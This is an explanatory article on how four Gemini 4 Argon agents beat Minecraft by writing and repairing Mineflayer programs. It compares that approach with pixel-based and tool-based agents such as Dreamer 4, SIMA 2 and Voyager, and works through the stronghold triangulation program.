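# How four Gemini 4 Argon agents beat Minecraft by writing and repairing 2,783 programs

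## The game, the agents and the 27-hour run in outline

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world of cubic blocks that they can dig up and build with. The game sets no compulsory goal, but it has a final boss, the Ender Dragon, and "beating" Minecraft usually means killing it. In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that a team of four AI agents had beaten the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. To their knowledge, this was the first time AI agents had completed it from start to finish on their own. Each agent played by writing a short computer program, running it, reading the text it returned and writing another, without seeing the screen or pressing any keys. The team ran 2,783 programs, more than a fifth of which ended in an error, and the agents' characters died 605 times.

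The researchers wanted to know whether general-purpose agents not built for Minecraft could pursue one goal for more than a day. Killing the dragon is a suitable test because it takes a long series of steps that depend on each other. Faldor and colleagues point out that MineDojo, a 2022 research platform for Minecraft agents, had already listed killing the dragon from a bare-handed start as one of its moonshot goals.

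### What it takes to reach the dragon

A new player appears, or "spawns", with empty hands in the Overworld, an ordinary landscape of forests, hills and caves. The dragon lives in a separate dimension, the End. To get there, a player needs materials from a third dimension, the Nether, and entering the Nether requires materials from the Overworld, so players can skip very few steps.

A player first needs tools, because bare hands can gather wood but not stone. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and smelted iron makes better tools. The route also depends on two other items made with iron, a bucket and a flint and steel, which lights fires.

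To enter the Nether, the player has to build a doorway of obsidian and light it with the flint and steel. Obsidian is a hard black rock that forms where water meets lava. A player can carry the two liquids in buckets and let the rock harden in place, or mine it with a diamond pickaxe, which takes longer to get because mining diamonds requires iron tools.

The Nether has lava lakes, hostile creatures and fortresses guarded by fiery monsters called blazes. A blaze may drop a blaze rod when it dies, which the player grinds into blaze powder. Endermen, tall creatures that teleport, drop ender pearls. The player combines one blaze powder with one pearl to make an Eye of Ender.

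Eyes of Ender have two uses. A thrown Eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that players are unlikely to find by digging at random. The stronghold contains a portal frame with twelve sockets, and the portal to the End opens once every socket holds an Eye.

In the End, ten crystals on top of obsidian pillars heal the dragon. A player who ignores them can keep hitting the dragon without killing it, so in practice the player has to destroy the crystals first.

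In survival mode, the standard way to play, a player that dies comes back to life at its bed or at the world's starting point. Its belongings stay where it died and vanish after five minutes. A team may therefore have to repeat steps it has already completed. For example, if the player carrying all twelve Eyes dies and nobody reaches the spot in time, the team has to go back for more pearls and blaze powder.

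### The model, the agents and the library

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model, a system that takes in and produces text, including program code. Google released it on October 13, 2026, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as the company's "latest frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Google recommends it for long, multi-step work in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science, but not specifically for games, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon For Developers, Businesses* (2026). Still, the model had learned a great deal from its training data about Minecraft and the software that the agents used to play it, so the chain of steps above was probably familiar to it from the start.

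A language model on its own only produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The agents in this run had the usual tools for software work, including a command line (or "shell"), file editing, web search and a workspace that tracked changes to code. They also had memory that lasted from one work session to the next, some of it private to each agent and some readable by the whole team.

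Four of these agents played, under the names janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. A fifth, the Observer, followed the session and reported on it but never entered the game. All five were instances of the same agent running the same model, each on its own cloud machine. Nobody assigned roles to the players, so any division of labor among them developed during the run.

The agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. With it, a program can check where a player is, how much health it has left, what it is carrying and which blocks and creatures are nearby. The program can also make the player dig, place blocks, craft items and attack. The researchers also loaded a pathfinding plugin, a human-written add-on that plans a walking route to a given point. This helps substantially, because an agent can name a destination on the far side of a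 hill and let the plugin handle the walking. Mineflayer also reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, which a human player couldn't see. But the library includes no guidance on how to play, such as the need to get iron, look for a fortress, or destroy the crystals before killing the dragon.

On each turn, the agent decides on a small piece of work, such as walking to certain coordinates and mining all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and writes a JavaScript program for it. The player's bot carries out the program on the game server until the work is finished or a time limit runs out. The agent then receives text giving the player's location, health and inventory, and what it found or what error stopped it. The agent reads this and writes the next program. The players' chat messages also arrive in the output of whichever program an agent runs next.

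### The rules of the run

The agents played Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 in survival mode, where players must gather their own resources and can burn, drown or die in a fight. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill a player.

Minecraft generates each world from a number called the *seed*. Anyone who knows the seed can work out where the fortresses and the stronghold are, and players who race through the game sometimes practice on a fixed seed. The researchers used a random seed, so the agents started on an unknown map. They also disabled cheat commands, which can give a player items or teleport it. No human gave any input during the run. The researchers could watch on a live dashboard. They could also pause or stop the session, but they found no reason to do either.

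The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game and a brief note that they were working as a team of four. Faldor and colleagues quote the paragraph with one omission. The agents had to defeat the Ender Dragon, beginning at the world's starting point, and were told, "This is the only criterion." They could use any means within the rules of survival mode and decide for themselves how to share the work.

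The agents also had general instructions, which are the same in every environment, to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write down lessons where the team could find them and report outcomes honestly. They were to pursue the objective without exploiting flaws in the environment or in the evaluation. Further instructions covered how to run code with the bot, how the chat worked and where to find Mineflayer's documentation. According to the researchers, none of this contained game strategy, so the agents had to plan the game from what the model already knew.

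### The run in figures

The table lists the thirteen milestones between the starting point and the dragon. Each time runs from the team's first program to the moment the first of the four players reached that milestone.

| Milestone | First reached | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min | Mining iron ore |
| Iron tools | 0 h 14 min | Mining diamonds |
| Bucket | 0 h 14 min | Carrying water and lava |
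| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min | Lighting the Nether portal |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min | Entering the Nether |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min | Fighting blazes |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min | One ingredient of the Eyes of Ender |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min | The other ingredient, as blaze powder |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min | Finding the stronghold and opening its portal |
| Stronghold | 13 h 17 min | Access to the End portal |
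| The End | 13 h 33 min | Meeting the dragon |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min | Doing damage that the dragon cannot heal |
| Ender Dragon defeated | 27 h 14 min | |

The pace was uneven. The team reached eight of the thirteen milestones in the first four and a quarter hours. Some luck with the map helped, as auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village close to where the team built its portal. Two gaps took up about 70 percent of the run. Almost six and a half hours passed between the first blaze rods and the first Eyes of Ender, mostly because the players struggled to carry blaze powder home without losing it. Thirteen hours passed between the team's arrival in the End and the destruction of the last crystal.

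The game kept running at its normal speed while the agents were reading and thinking, so a monster could attack a player whose agent was still working on its next program. The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and spanned about 81 Minecraft days, which take 27 hours at the normal 20 minutes each. The game stopped only during six server restarts, which took about 20 minutes in total and are included in the run's length.

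| Player | Programs | Chat messages | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 | Made tools, found the fortress, worked out where the stronghold was |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 | Gathered food and supplies, destroyed six of the ten crystals |
| auratian | 735 | 53 | Lit the Nether portal, worked out how to reach the crystals |
| bulicame | 675 | 47 | Helped build shelters for hunting Endermen, struck the final blow |
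| **Team** | **2,783** | **229** | |

These counts stop at the dragon's death, but the session went on for another day, in which the players ran 56 more programs. They shared the work fairly evenly, with the busiest player running only 89 more programs than the least busy. On average, each player started a new program every two and a third minutes and died about every eleven minutes, most often to a monster. The players sent roughly one chat message for every twelve programs.

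## Choosing how an agent acts: key presses, ready-made tools or written programs

Anyone who wants a language model to play a game has to decide how its text will control the game. Faldor and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon write programs. They could instead have let it press keys and move a mouse, as a human player does, or choose from commands that a programmer had already written.

Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, in steps called *ticks*, but a large model takes seconds to answer, so all three approaches need something faster to control the player from tick to tick. With key presses, this is usually a smaller model trained on recorded play. With ready-made tools, it is code written by a human programmer, and with written programs, it is code written by the large model.

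### Key presses and pixels

An agent that uses a keyboard and mouse can in principle play any game. It needs no special library and sees only what a human player sees. But it has to learn everything, down to how far to move the mouse to face a tree, and even a short task takes thousands of actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that people who know Minecraft take about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, which comes to 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at one per tick. The researchers set this task for Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practiced in the game. It first learned a *world model*, a network that predicts the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Dreamer 4 then practiced inside this world model, which generated the consequences of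 each action, while another part of the network estimated whether the imagined play had achieved the task.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in the real game 1,000 times, for an hour each time, starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of these attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. The Argon team had iron tools after 14 minutes. Dreamer 4 also had help with planning from a fixed sequence of prompts that specified which item to get next.

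The rate was low partly because Dreamer 4 could not practice in the game, as earlier agents that found diamonds had done. Hafner and colleagues ruled out practice because they were interested in cases such as robots, where letting a half-trained agent practice is often unsafe. Dreamer 4 did much better than the alternatives under the same restriction. When the researchers trained Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, on the same recordings, it made an iron pickaxe in only 11 percent of attempts.

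In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) also started from a general model, but trained it on many different games. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model, trained further on human play in a range of 3D worlds. It receives video and produces text, which ordinary software turns into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. Minecraft was not among the training games, so the team used it to test how well the agent coped with an unfamiliar game. The test covered 50 kinds of short task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, all far simpler than killing a dragon. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor had completed tasks of two. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19 percent of their first attempts at a sample of 16 tasks, so the tasks were not trivial for a beginner.

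The extra training made a large difference. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0 percent, even though the team worked hard on the prompts. The SIMA Team concluded that a model does not learn to act in a 3D world just by training on text and images. But the training also left SIMA 2 scoring 8.4 percent lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15.4 percent lower on a mathematics one and 19.5 percent lower on a science one. The team regards these losses as modest, though they would matter more for an agent that had to plan for a whole day.

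The team chose a small model partly because a larger one would respond too slowly. For more complicated tasks, they had Gemini Pro follow the video at a slower pace, plan what to do, and send plain-language instructions to SIMA 2, which pressed the keys.

General models have improved since those tests. In 2026 an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through all of Portal, a 3D puzzle game. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports 3,336 tool calls. The result suggests that the 2025 figures for untrained models are out of date. It is weaker evidence about Minecraft, because Portal's puzzles are the same for every player and most give the player time to think, whereas a Minecraft zombie keeps attacking.

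### Ready-made tools

A tool, in this sense, is a named command with blanks to fill in. One tool might mine a given number of blocks of a given kind. The model picks the tool and fills in the blanks, often in JSON, a standard text format for labeled data, and code that a person wrote earlier carries out the command. A single call can cover many seconds of walking and digging. Because the model doesn't write any loops, it also can't get stuck in a badly written one. But it can only do what the author of the tools foresaw, or what it can do by combining them.

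Agents of this general type have already killed the dragon. Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects from September 2026. In one, published under the name AI Bengineering, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon on September 15 using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. It played on Normal difficulty, one step above the Argon run's Easy setting. The other project, by R. Malde, paired a planner with a second model that selected the actions. Its world was easier, set to Peaceful difficulty, where most hostile monsters do not appear, and using a fixed seed that speedrunners use.

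These two kills narrow Google DeepMind's claim to a first. Faldor and colleagues limit the claim to agents using the standard Mineflayer library, with no map scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by people. Without those conditions, the Claude agent has a good claim to have beaten the game earlier, alone and on a harder setting.

The conditions are reasonable, but they mark a difference of degree. Mineflayer's functions for digging, crafting and attacking are also commands that people wrote for Minecraft, and the pathfinding plugin handles much of the navigation. The 37 tools do more per command. Their author deserves more credit for a command that finds and kills a blaze, which contains some strategy, than for one that walks to a point and leaves the strategy to the model.

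### Written programs, from robots to Voyager

*Code as action* means that the model writes a program that carries out the actions. The idea developed in robotics. *Code as Policies* (2022), a paper from Google's robotics group, used language models trained to complete computer code. The researchers showed a model several commands in plain English, each followed by code that carried it out, and then gave it a new command. The model wrote code for that command in the same style. Its programs could use an object detector's output to work out where the robot should move, call the functions that moved it, and repeat this in a loop.

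If the model used a function that did not exist, the system had the model write that function, and then any missing functions inside it. This let the model start with a rough outline and fill in the details later. The method also helped with ordinary programming, solving 39.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, which was the best result at the time.

This approach is hard to apply to robots. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of research on code-writing models, identifies the link to the physical world as the main bottleneck. Code works with exact symbols, but a robot's movements are continuous, partly random and sensitive to calibration and contact. Minecraft is much easier because its landscape consists of blocks at whole-number coordinates, which Mineflayer reports exactly, so a program can dig up a particular block without finding it in a picture.

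*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to Minecraft. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, the same library that the Argon agents used three years later. The researchers preferred code to low-level movements because a program can describe an action that takes time and can call other programs. Voyager's goal was to discover as many different things as possible, not to kill the dragon. The researchers built three components around the model.

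The first was an automatic *curriculum*, which chose the next task. GPT-4 received the player's inventory, health, position and surroundings, along with lists of the tasks Voyager had completed or failed. It then proposed a new task that should not be too hard. For example, a player who starts in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

Voyager then wrote and repaired the program in a loop. GPT-4 wrote a first version, the system ran it, and the next prompt included error messages from the JavaScript interpreter and messages from the game functions, such as one explaining that an iron chestplate needed seven more ingots. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", got an error message that no such item existed, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 acted as a critic. It looked at the player's state, judged whether the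 task was complete and, if not, suggested what to do. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager dropped the task and got another from the curriculum.

When the critic accepted a result, the system stored the program in a *skill library* with a short description, searchable by meaning. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and included them in the prompt, so GPT-4 could call them instead of starting from scratch.

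Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with other ways of organizing a GPT-4 agent. AutoGPT, the most successful of these, splits a large goal into smaller ones. It received the same kinds of game feedback and error messages as Voyager but had no curriculum, critic or skill library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds, up to a maximum of 160, that each system needed to make its first tool of each material. Each system had three runs.

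| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager was far ahead of AutoGPT, but the skill library explains little of its early lead. The library helps more with iron and diamond tools, which build on earlier steps. With only three runs per system, small differences such as 9 rounds against 11 are not meaningful, and a single diamond tool is weak evidence.

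The library was more useful when the researchers moved Voyager to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed every task in all three attempts, in about 20 rounds each. Without the library, it needed between 26 and 36 rounds and failed once. AutoGPT failed every task on its own, but succeeded in 4 of its 12 attempts when the researchers gave it Voyager's library. Code has a practical advantage over skills that a network learns through training, because one agent can give a program to another and a person can read it.

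### What Voyager's parts contributed

Wang and colleagues also ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They counted how many different items each version discovered.

- Replacing the curriculum with a random choice of tasks cut the number by 93 percent, because many tasks are impossible in the wrong order. A curriculum that people had written by hand also did worse than the automatic one.
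- Removing the critic cut it by 73 percent, the largest loss from any of the three kinds of feedback. Without the critic, Voyager had no good way of deciding whether to move on or try again.
- With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with the older GPT-3.5.
- Without the skill library, Voyager tended to level off in the later stages.

Choosing tasks at random did the most damage. Going back to GPT-3.5 did the second most, a loss of about 82 percent, which was more than the loss from removing the critic. How much the choice of tasks matters probably depends on the goal. If a system scores points for finding new things, choosing what to look for next largely determines its score. An agent that has to kill the dragon can take most of its task order from the game, provided that it knows the game.

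Faldor and colleagues gave the Argon agents no curriculum, critic or skill library. They gave the agents general instructions to check results, build reusable tools and write down lessons, which serve some of the same purposes, but the agents had to work out how to do these things. The newer models also handled space better. Voyager, which received only text, built a Nether portal with help from people who either looked at the structure and told it what to correct or broke the job into steps. The Argon agents also received only text, but they built and lit theirs in under two hours without human help.

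None of Voyager's ablations tested the choice to act through code, because every version still wrote programs. Wang and colleagues also declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from pixels, which they considered unfair because Mineflayer handled seeing and moving for Voyager.

### Code against structured tool calls

Outside Minecraft, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) directly compared agents that act by writing Python, a method it introduced as CodeAct, with agents that give commands as plain text or JSON. In CodeAct, an interpreter runs the code and returns the output or the error, which the model uses to correct its last action or choose the next one.

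For most of the models, code did as well as the other formats or better. It raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30 percent fewer actions.

The researchers give several reasons for the advantage. Models see a great deal of code in training, and code can use existing software packages, store results, test conditions and repeat steps. Repetition matters a lot in Minecraft. Suppose an agent wants all seven pieces of iron ore within 16 blocks. If its only tool digs one block, it needs at least seven calls, and the model has to read each result before making the next call. A program can find the ore, sort it by distance and dig it up in one loop. A tool that mines all the nearby ore would be just as quick, but someone would have to think of writing it first.

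Code should help most when a task needs many small steps in a combination that nobody prepared for, and should help little when one well-made tool does the whole job. The CodeAct results come from early 2024 models. Newer models may be better at both formats, so the gap could be quite different today.

### How much of the game one decision covers

In the Argon run, code eased the speed problem by letting the model make decisions less often. The median program controlled the player for 33.5 seconds, or 670 ticks at 20 ticks a second, without any further decision from the model.

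The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes (98,040 seconds), or about 1.96 million ticks. With four players in the game throughout, that makes about 7.8 million player-ticks. The agents made roughly 24,000 calls to the model, so each call covered about 330 ticks on average, or a little over 16 seconds of one player's game time.

An experienced human makes 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find one diamond. The Argon team happened to make about the same number of model calls in its entire run.

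This does not mean the Argon team did the same work with less computing. Dreamer 4 is a small network that needs little computing for each action and can keep up with the game on a single graphics processor, whereas a call to Argon is slow. The players had programs running only about 40 percent of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing. If all the model calls fell in that other 60 percent, each took about ten seconds, or 200 ticks. At that speed, Argon could not have fought a blaze by choosing one key press at a time.

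The agents also made between eight and nine model calls for every program they ran. A coding agent can use calls to read files, check its notes or edit code, so most calls need not move the player.

A running program can respond at the speed of the game. When janesick threw an Eye of Ender to locate the stronghold, its program recorded the Eye's position every 50 milliseconds, or once per tick. But a program responds only to what the model thought of beforehand. If it never checks the player's health, the player may go on mining while a skeleton shoots at it. A key-pressing agent gets a new picture many times a second and can change what it does in response. An agent that uses ready-made tools depends on whoever wrote the tools to have included checks like the one for health.

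### What free code costs

Faldor and colleagues accept that playing from pixels remains much harder than what their agents did. It is less clear that programs are better than ready-made tools, since agents have now killed the dragon with each approach. The systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

| System | How it acts | Conditions | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Keys and mouse, from pixels | Random worlds, one hour per attempt | Diamond in 0.7 percent of attempts |
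| SIMA 2 | Keys and mouse, from pixels | Short tasks in an unfamiliar game | Completed tasks of 26 kinds out of 50 |
| Voyager | Programs | 160 rounds of prompting | Diamond tool in one run of three |
| Claude Opus 5 agent | 37 ready-made tools | One agent, Normal difficulty | Dragon killed |
| Malde's agent | Planner and action-selection model | Fixed seed, Peaceful difficulty | Dragon killed |
| Argon team | Programs | Four agents, random seed, Easy difficulty | Dragon killed |

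None of these studies holds the model fixed and changes only the form of action in Minecraft. A useful experiment would give Argon the 37 tools in some runs and let it write its own code in others, on the same maps and at the same difficulty. Until someone does this, the case for code rests on the CodeAct comparison and the arithmetic above. Both give good reason to expect code to beat tools that each do one small thing, but little reason to expect it to beat 37 tools carefully designed for Minecraft.

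Free code also brings problems that tools mostly avoid. The most common is a mistake about the library. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes called functions that did not exist and tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which the game does not allow. Argon is a much stronger programmer, but 22 percent of the team's programs still ended in an error. A tool's developer can find such mistakes before the game starts, but an agent that writes its own code can make a new one in any program, while its player is exposed to danger.

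A program can also get stuck in a loop, waiting for something that never happens, such as an Enderman coming within reach. The Argon agents set a time limit for each program, but code from a program that had passed its limit could keep running and move the player while the next program was also doing so. The agents eventually wrote a helper function to make old code stop itself.

Finally, free code is harder to supervise. Someone who gives an agent 37 tools can read the list and know roughly what the agent can do. With free code, the limits have to come from the environment in which it runs. In the Argon run, the programs inside the game could not start other processes or write files, and the server kept a copy of every program and its output. Wang and colleagues warned that a system like Voyager would need further safety constraints before anyone used it on a physical robot. Some later projects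 seek a compromise between fixed tools and free code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems that act through code, describes Code-BT, which converts a model's programs into a more restricted robot controller, and NormCode, which keeps data isolated and leaves the program's logic open to inspection.

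## Writing, running and reading back one program

Each Argon agent works on its own cloud machine, while the bot that controls its player runs on the game server. The agent reaches the bot through a command-line client that it starts from its shell. The agents had no other way to act in the game, so every block they dug and chat message they sent went through this client.

### From submission to result

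The agent submits each program with a time limit, 60 seconds by default. The client sends the code to the bot and waits until the program finishes or time runs out. It then prints what the program logged and returned, or the error that stopped it, along with any new chat messages.

A program *logs* a line of text while it is running, for example to record that the player has reached a cave. It *returns* a value once, at the end. When the time limit passes, the client stops waiting, although some of the program's code may keep running in the game.

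What an agent knows about the game therefore depends largely on what it wrote its programs to report. Suppose a skeleton takes half the player's health while a program digs for 50 seconds, and the program returns only the number of blocks dug. The agent will not find out about the lost health until a later program reads it.

### What a short program looks like

The following program carries out the earlier example, in which a player mines the iron ore within 16 blocks. It is an illustration and does not come from the run.

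```js
// Illustrative example, not a program from the run
const { goals } = require('mineflayer-pathfinder');

const pickaxe = bot.inventory.items()
  .find(item => item.name === 'stone_pickaxe');
await bot.equip(pickaxe, 'hand');

const ores = bot.findBlocks({
  matching: bot.registry.blocksByName.iron_ore.id,
  maxDistance: 16,
  count: 10
});
console.log('Blocks of iron ore found:', ores.length);

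for (const p of ores) {
  await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalGetToBlock(p.x, p.y, p.z));
  await bot.dig(bot.blockAt(p));
}

return {
  health: bot.health,
  items: bot.inventory.items().map(item => item.name + ' x' + item.count)
};
```

The first line loads part of the pathfinding plugin. The program then puts a stone pickaxe in the player's hand, finds up to ten blocks of iron ore and logs how many it found. The player walks to each block and digs it up. Finally, the program returns the player's health and inventory, so the agent can check how much iron the player picked up.

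The word `await` appears three times, in front of the actions that take time. It makes the program pause until the action finishes. Without it, the program would start the player walking to the ore and then run the next line, which tells the player to dig, before the player had arrived.

A function that can pause like this is *asynchronous*. While it waits, the rest of the bot's software continues to receive server updates about monsters and blocks and to move the player along the planned route. Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, normally does one thing at a time, so a loop that never paused would stop everything else, including these updates.

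The client puts the agent's code inside an asynchronous function and passes that function an object named `bot`, which the code uses to read and control the player, so the example can use `await` and `bot` without any setup. The researchers added no helper functions of their own, whereas Voyager's GPT-4 could call ready-made ones, such as a function that explores until it finds something.

### What a program may and may not do

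A program has access to everything in Mineflayer, and Faldor and colleagues list two further things that it may do:

- It may load Node.js's built-in modules and the Mineflayer packages installed on the server. These packages include the pathfinding plugin in the example.
- It may leave values on the *global object*, a store that outlives the program. One program can save the position of a chest there, and a later program can read it.

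The bans on starting other processes and writing files apply only to the program on the game server. The agent that wrote the program can write files freely on its own machine. To reuse code, the agent can save it there and paste it into a later program, or store it on the global object, where it remains until the bot's software stops.

Faldor and colleagues do not list network access among the things they blocked, and Node.js has built-in modules for contacting other computers. An agent could therefore, in principle, have looked up advice or downloaded somebody else's Minecraft code. They report that none of the programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and that neither the players' chat nor the Observer's report mentions one.

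### What the number 2,783 counts

The figure of 2,783 leaves out the 56 programs from the day after the win, which bring the session's total to 2,839. It also leaves out code that an agent wrote on its own machine and never sent to the bot. Each run counts as one program, whatever its length, so one that only lists the player's inventory counts as much as one that builds a bridge. If an agent changes one number in a program and runs it again, that makes two programs.

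Faldor and colleagues do not say how many of the programs were near-copies of earlier ones, but the agents certainly repeated some code, since they carried the same helper code from program to program. The figure of 2,783 is therefore a good measure of how often the agents acted, but not of how much original code they wrote. The programs were also probably much smaller than what a software company would call a program.

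### Where the time went

Each player started a new program about every 141 seconds and had one running about 40 percent of the time, so the average cycle looked like this:

| Part of the cycle | Average time |
|---|---|
| Program running | 56 seconds |
| Reading the result, thinking and writing the next program | 85 seconds |
| **Total** | **141 seconds** |

The server restarts hardly affect these figures. Spread over all the programs, they account for less than two seconds each.

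Programs ran for an average of 56 seconds, well above the median of 33.5 seconds. Since half of them took 33.5 seconds or less, the other half must have averaged at least about 79 seconds. This is above the default limit of 60 seconds, so the agents must often have set a longer one. The same conclusion would hold if programs had been running only 35 percent of the time, because the longer half would still have averaged at least 65 seconds.

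Writing longer programs reduced the total time spent between programs. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of digging, and the agent needs 85 seconds between programs, whatever their length. Splitting the job into 30-second programs takes 20 programs, with about 28 minutes spent between them. Two-minute programs reduce that to five programs and about seven minutes. But the player then digs for two minutes at a time without the model checking on it, so any danger the agent did not foresee has longer to do harm.

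The average gap between programs (85 seconds, or about 1,700 ticks) is also a risk because the text the agent reads goes out of date. The text may show full health and no monsters nearby, but it describes the player's situation when the last program ended. A carefully written program therefore starts by checking the player's condition again.

The cycle also slows conversation, because chat arrives only with a program's output. A warning about lava that just misses one output has to wait for the next, on average 141 seconds later, and the player may have walked into the lava by then.

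### Finding the stronghold with two throws

The best-documented program of the run is the one janesick used to find the stronghold. Three minutes after the team made its first Eyes of Ender, janesick knew where to go.

An Eye of Ender shows a direction but not a distance. Players can follow that direction by throwing an Eye, walking for a while and throwing another, but Eyes sometimes shatter, and the team needed twelve for the portal. A method that uses fewer Eyes is to throw two from different places and work out where their lines of flight cross. Surveyors use the same method, called *triangulation*, to locate distant hilltops.

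#### Measuring the flight

Minecraft gives every position as three numbers, x, y and z, measured in blocks one meter long. The x value increases toward the east, y is the height, and z increases toward the south.

The program that Faldor and colleagues published in abridged form handles the second throw. It first throws the Eye in the player's hand. Then, for up to four and a half seconds, it repeatedly searches for an Eye of Ender within 30 blocks of the player and records its position to four decimal places. It pauses for 50 milliseconds between measurements, so it can take about 90 at most. A thrown Eye travels about 12 blocks, according to *Eye of Ender*, a page in wiki.ronlab.site's copy of the Minecraft Wiki.

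From these positions, janesick could get a starting point and a direction, which together make a *ray*, a line that starts at one point and continues forever. The first throw had already given one:

- The ray starts at x = 17.5, z = −164.526.
- For each block along the ray, x increases by 0.323733 and z falls by 0.946149.

The ray therefore runs about 19 degrees east of north. The squares of the two direction numbers add up to 1, so one step along the ray is one block long.

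These numbers are written directly into the second program. Presumably an earlier program printed them, and janesick read them and copied them into the new code.

#### Finding where the rays cross

Let the first ray start at (x₁, z₁) with direction (a₁, b₁), and the second at (x₂, z₂) with direction (a₂, b₂). After t₁ blocks along the first ray and t₂ blocks along the second, the two positions must be the same:

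```
x₁ + t₁a₁ = x₂ + t₂a₂
z₁ + t₁b₁ = z₂ + t₂b₂
```

These are two equations with two unknowns, t₁ and t₂. To solve them, the program first works out a number called the *determinant*, here D, and then divides by it:

```
D  = a₂b₁ − a₁b₂
t₁ = [(z₂ − z₁)a₂ − (x₂ − x₁)b₂] / D
```

Putting t₁ back into the first ray gives the crossing point.

In a made-up example, one Eye starts at (0, 0) and flies in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a second starts at (300, 0) and flies in the direction (0, 1). Then D = 0 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.6, and t₁ = (0 − 300) / −0.6 = 500. The point 500 blocks along the first ray is (300, 400), which is also on the second ray, 400 blocks from its start.

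If the two rays are parallel, they never cross and D is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divides only if the absolute value of D is larger than one millionth. The answer can still be inaccurate if the rays are nearly parallel. Both directions have length 1, so the absolute value of D equals the sine of the angle between the rays. When that angle is small, so is D, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the measurements.

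The angle between the two rays was probably small, because janesick can hardly have gone more than a few hundred blocks in the three minutes between throws, and the stronghold was well over a thousand blocks away. If the second throw was 200 blocks to one side of the first, the rays would meet at an angle of about nine degrees, and an error of one degree in the second direction would move the crossing by more than 140 blocks. A person judging the direction by eye could easily be a degree off.

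The program could do much better because Mineflayer reports positions as exact numbers. If janesick calculated each direction from the two ends of a 12-block flight, rounding to four decimal places would shift a ray by about a hundredth of a block at a distance of 1,280 blocks. The small angle between the rays would magnify this error, but their crossing point would still move by less than a tenth of a block.

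#### Checking the answer

The program put the crossing at x = 432, z = −1376. Faldor and colleagues published the numbers for the first ray but not for the second, so a reader cannot repeat the whole calculation. It is possible to check that the crossing lies on the first ray. Going 1,280.4 blocks along it gives:

```
x =   17.5   + 1,280.4 × 0.323733 =    432.0
z = −164.526 − 1,280.4 × 0.946149 = −1,376.0
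```

The ray passes within about two hundredths of a block of the published point.

The portal room was at x = 463, z = −1406, which is 31 blocks farther east and 30 blocks farther north, or about 43 blocks away in a straight line. Eyes of Ender do not point to the portal room, so this distance is not the error in janesick's measurement. Even if it were, 43 blocks would be a small error over 1,280 blocks.

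### Where an Eye of Ender points

Minecraft divides its map into squares of 16 by 16 blocks called *chunks*. The game builds each stronghold outward from a spiral staircase, and an Eye flies toward the chunk that contains the staircase. Since version 1.19, the Eyes have led to that chunk's north-west corner, but the staircase is always four blocks east and four blocks south of the corner. Players have complained about this for years, and *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner*, a report on the Minecraft bug tracker Mojira, describes the fault.

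The place Eyes of Ender lead to has changed several times. According to *Eyes of Ender don't point to stronghold stairwell like they were supposed*, an entry on the older bug tracker of Minecraft's developer, Mojang, they led to the staircase in test versions of 1.9. From the finished version of 1.9 until 1.18.2, they led to the middle of the chunk.

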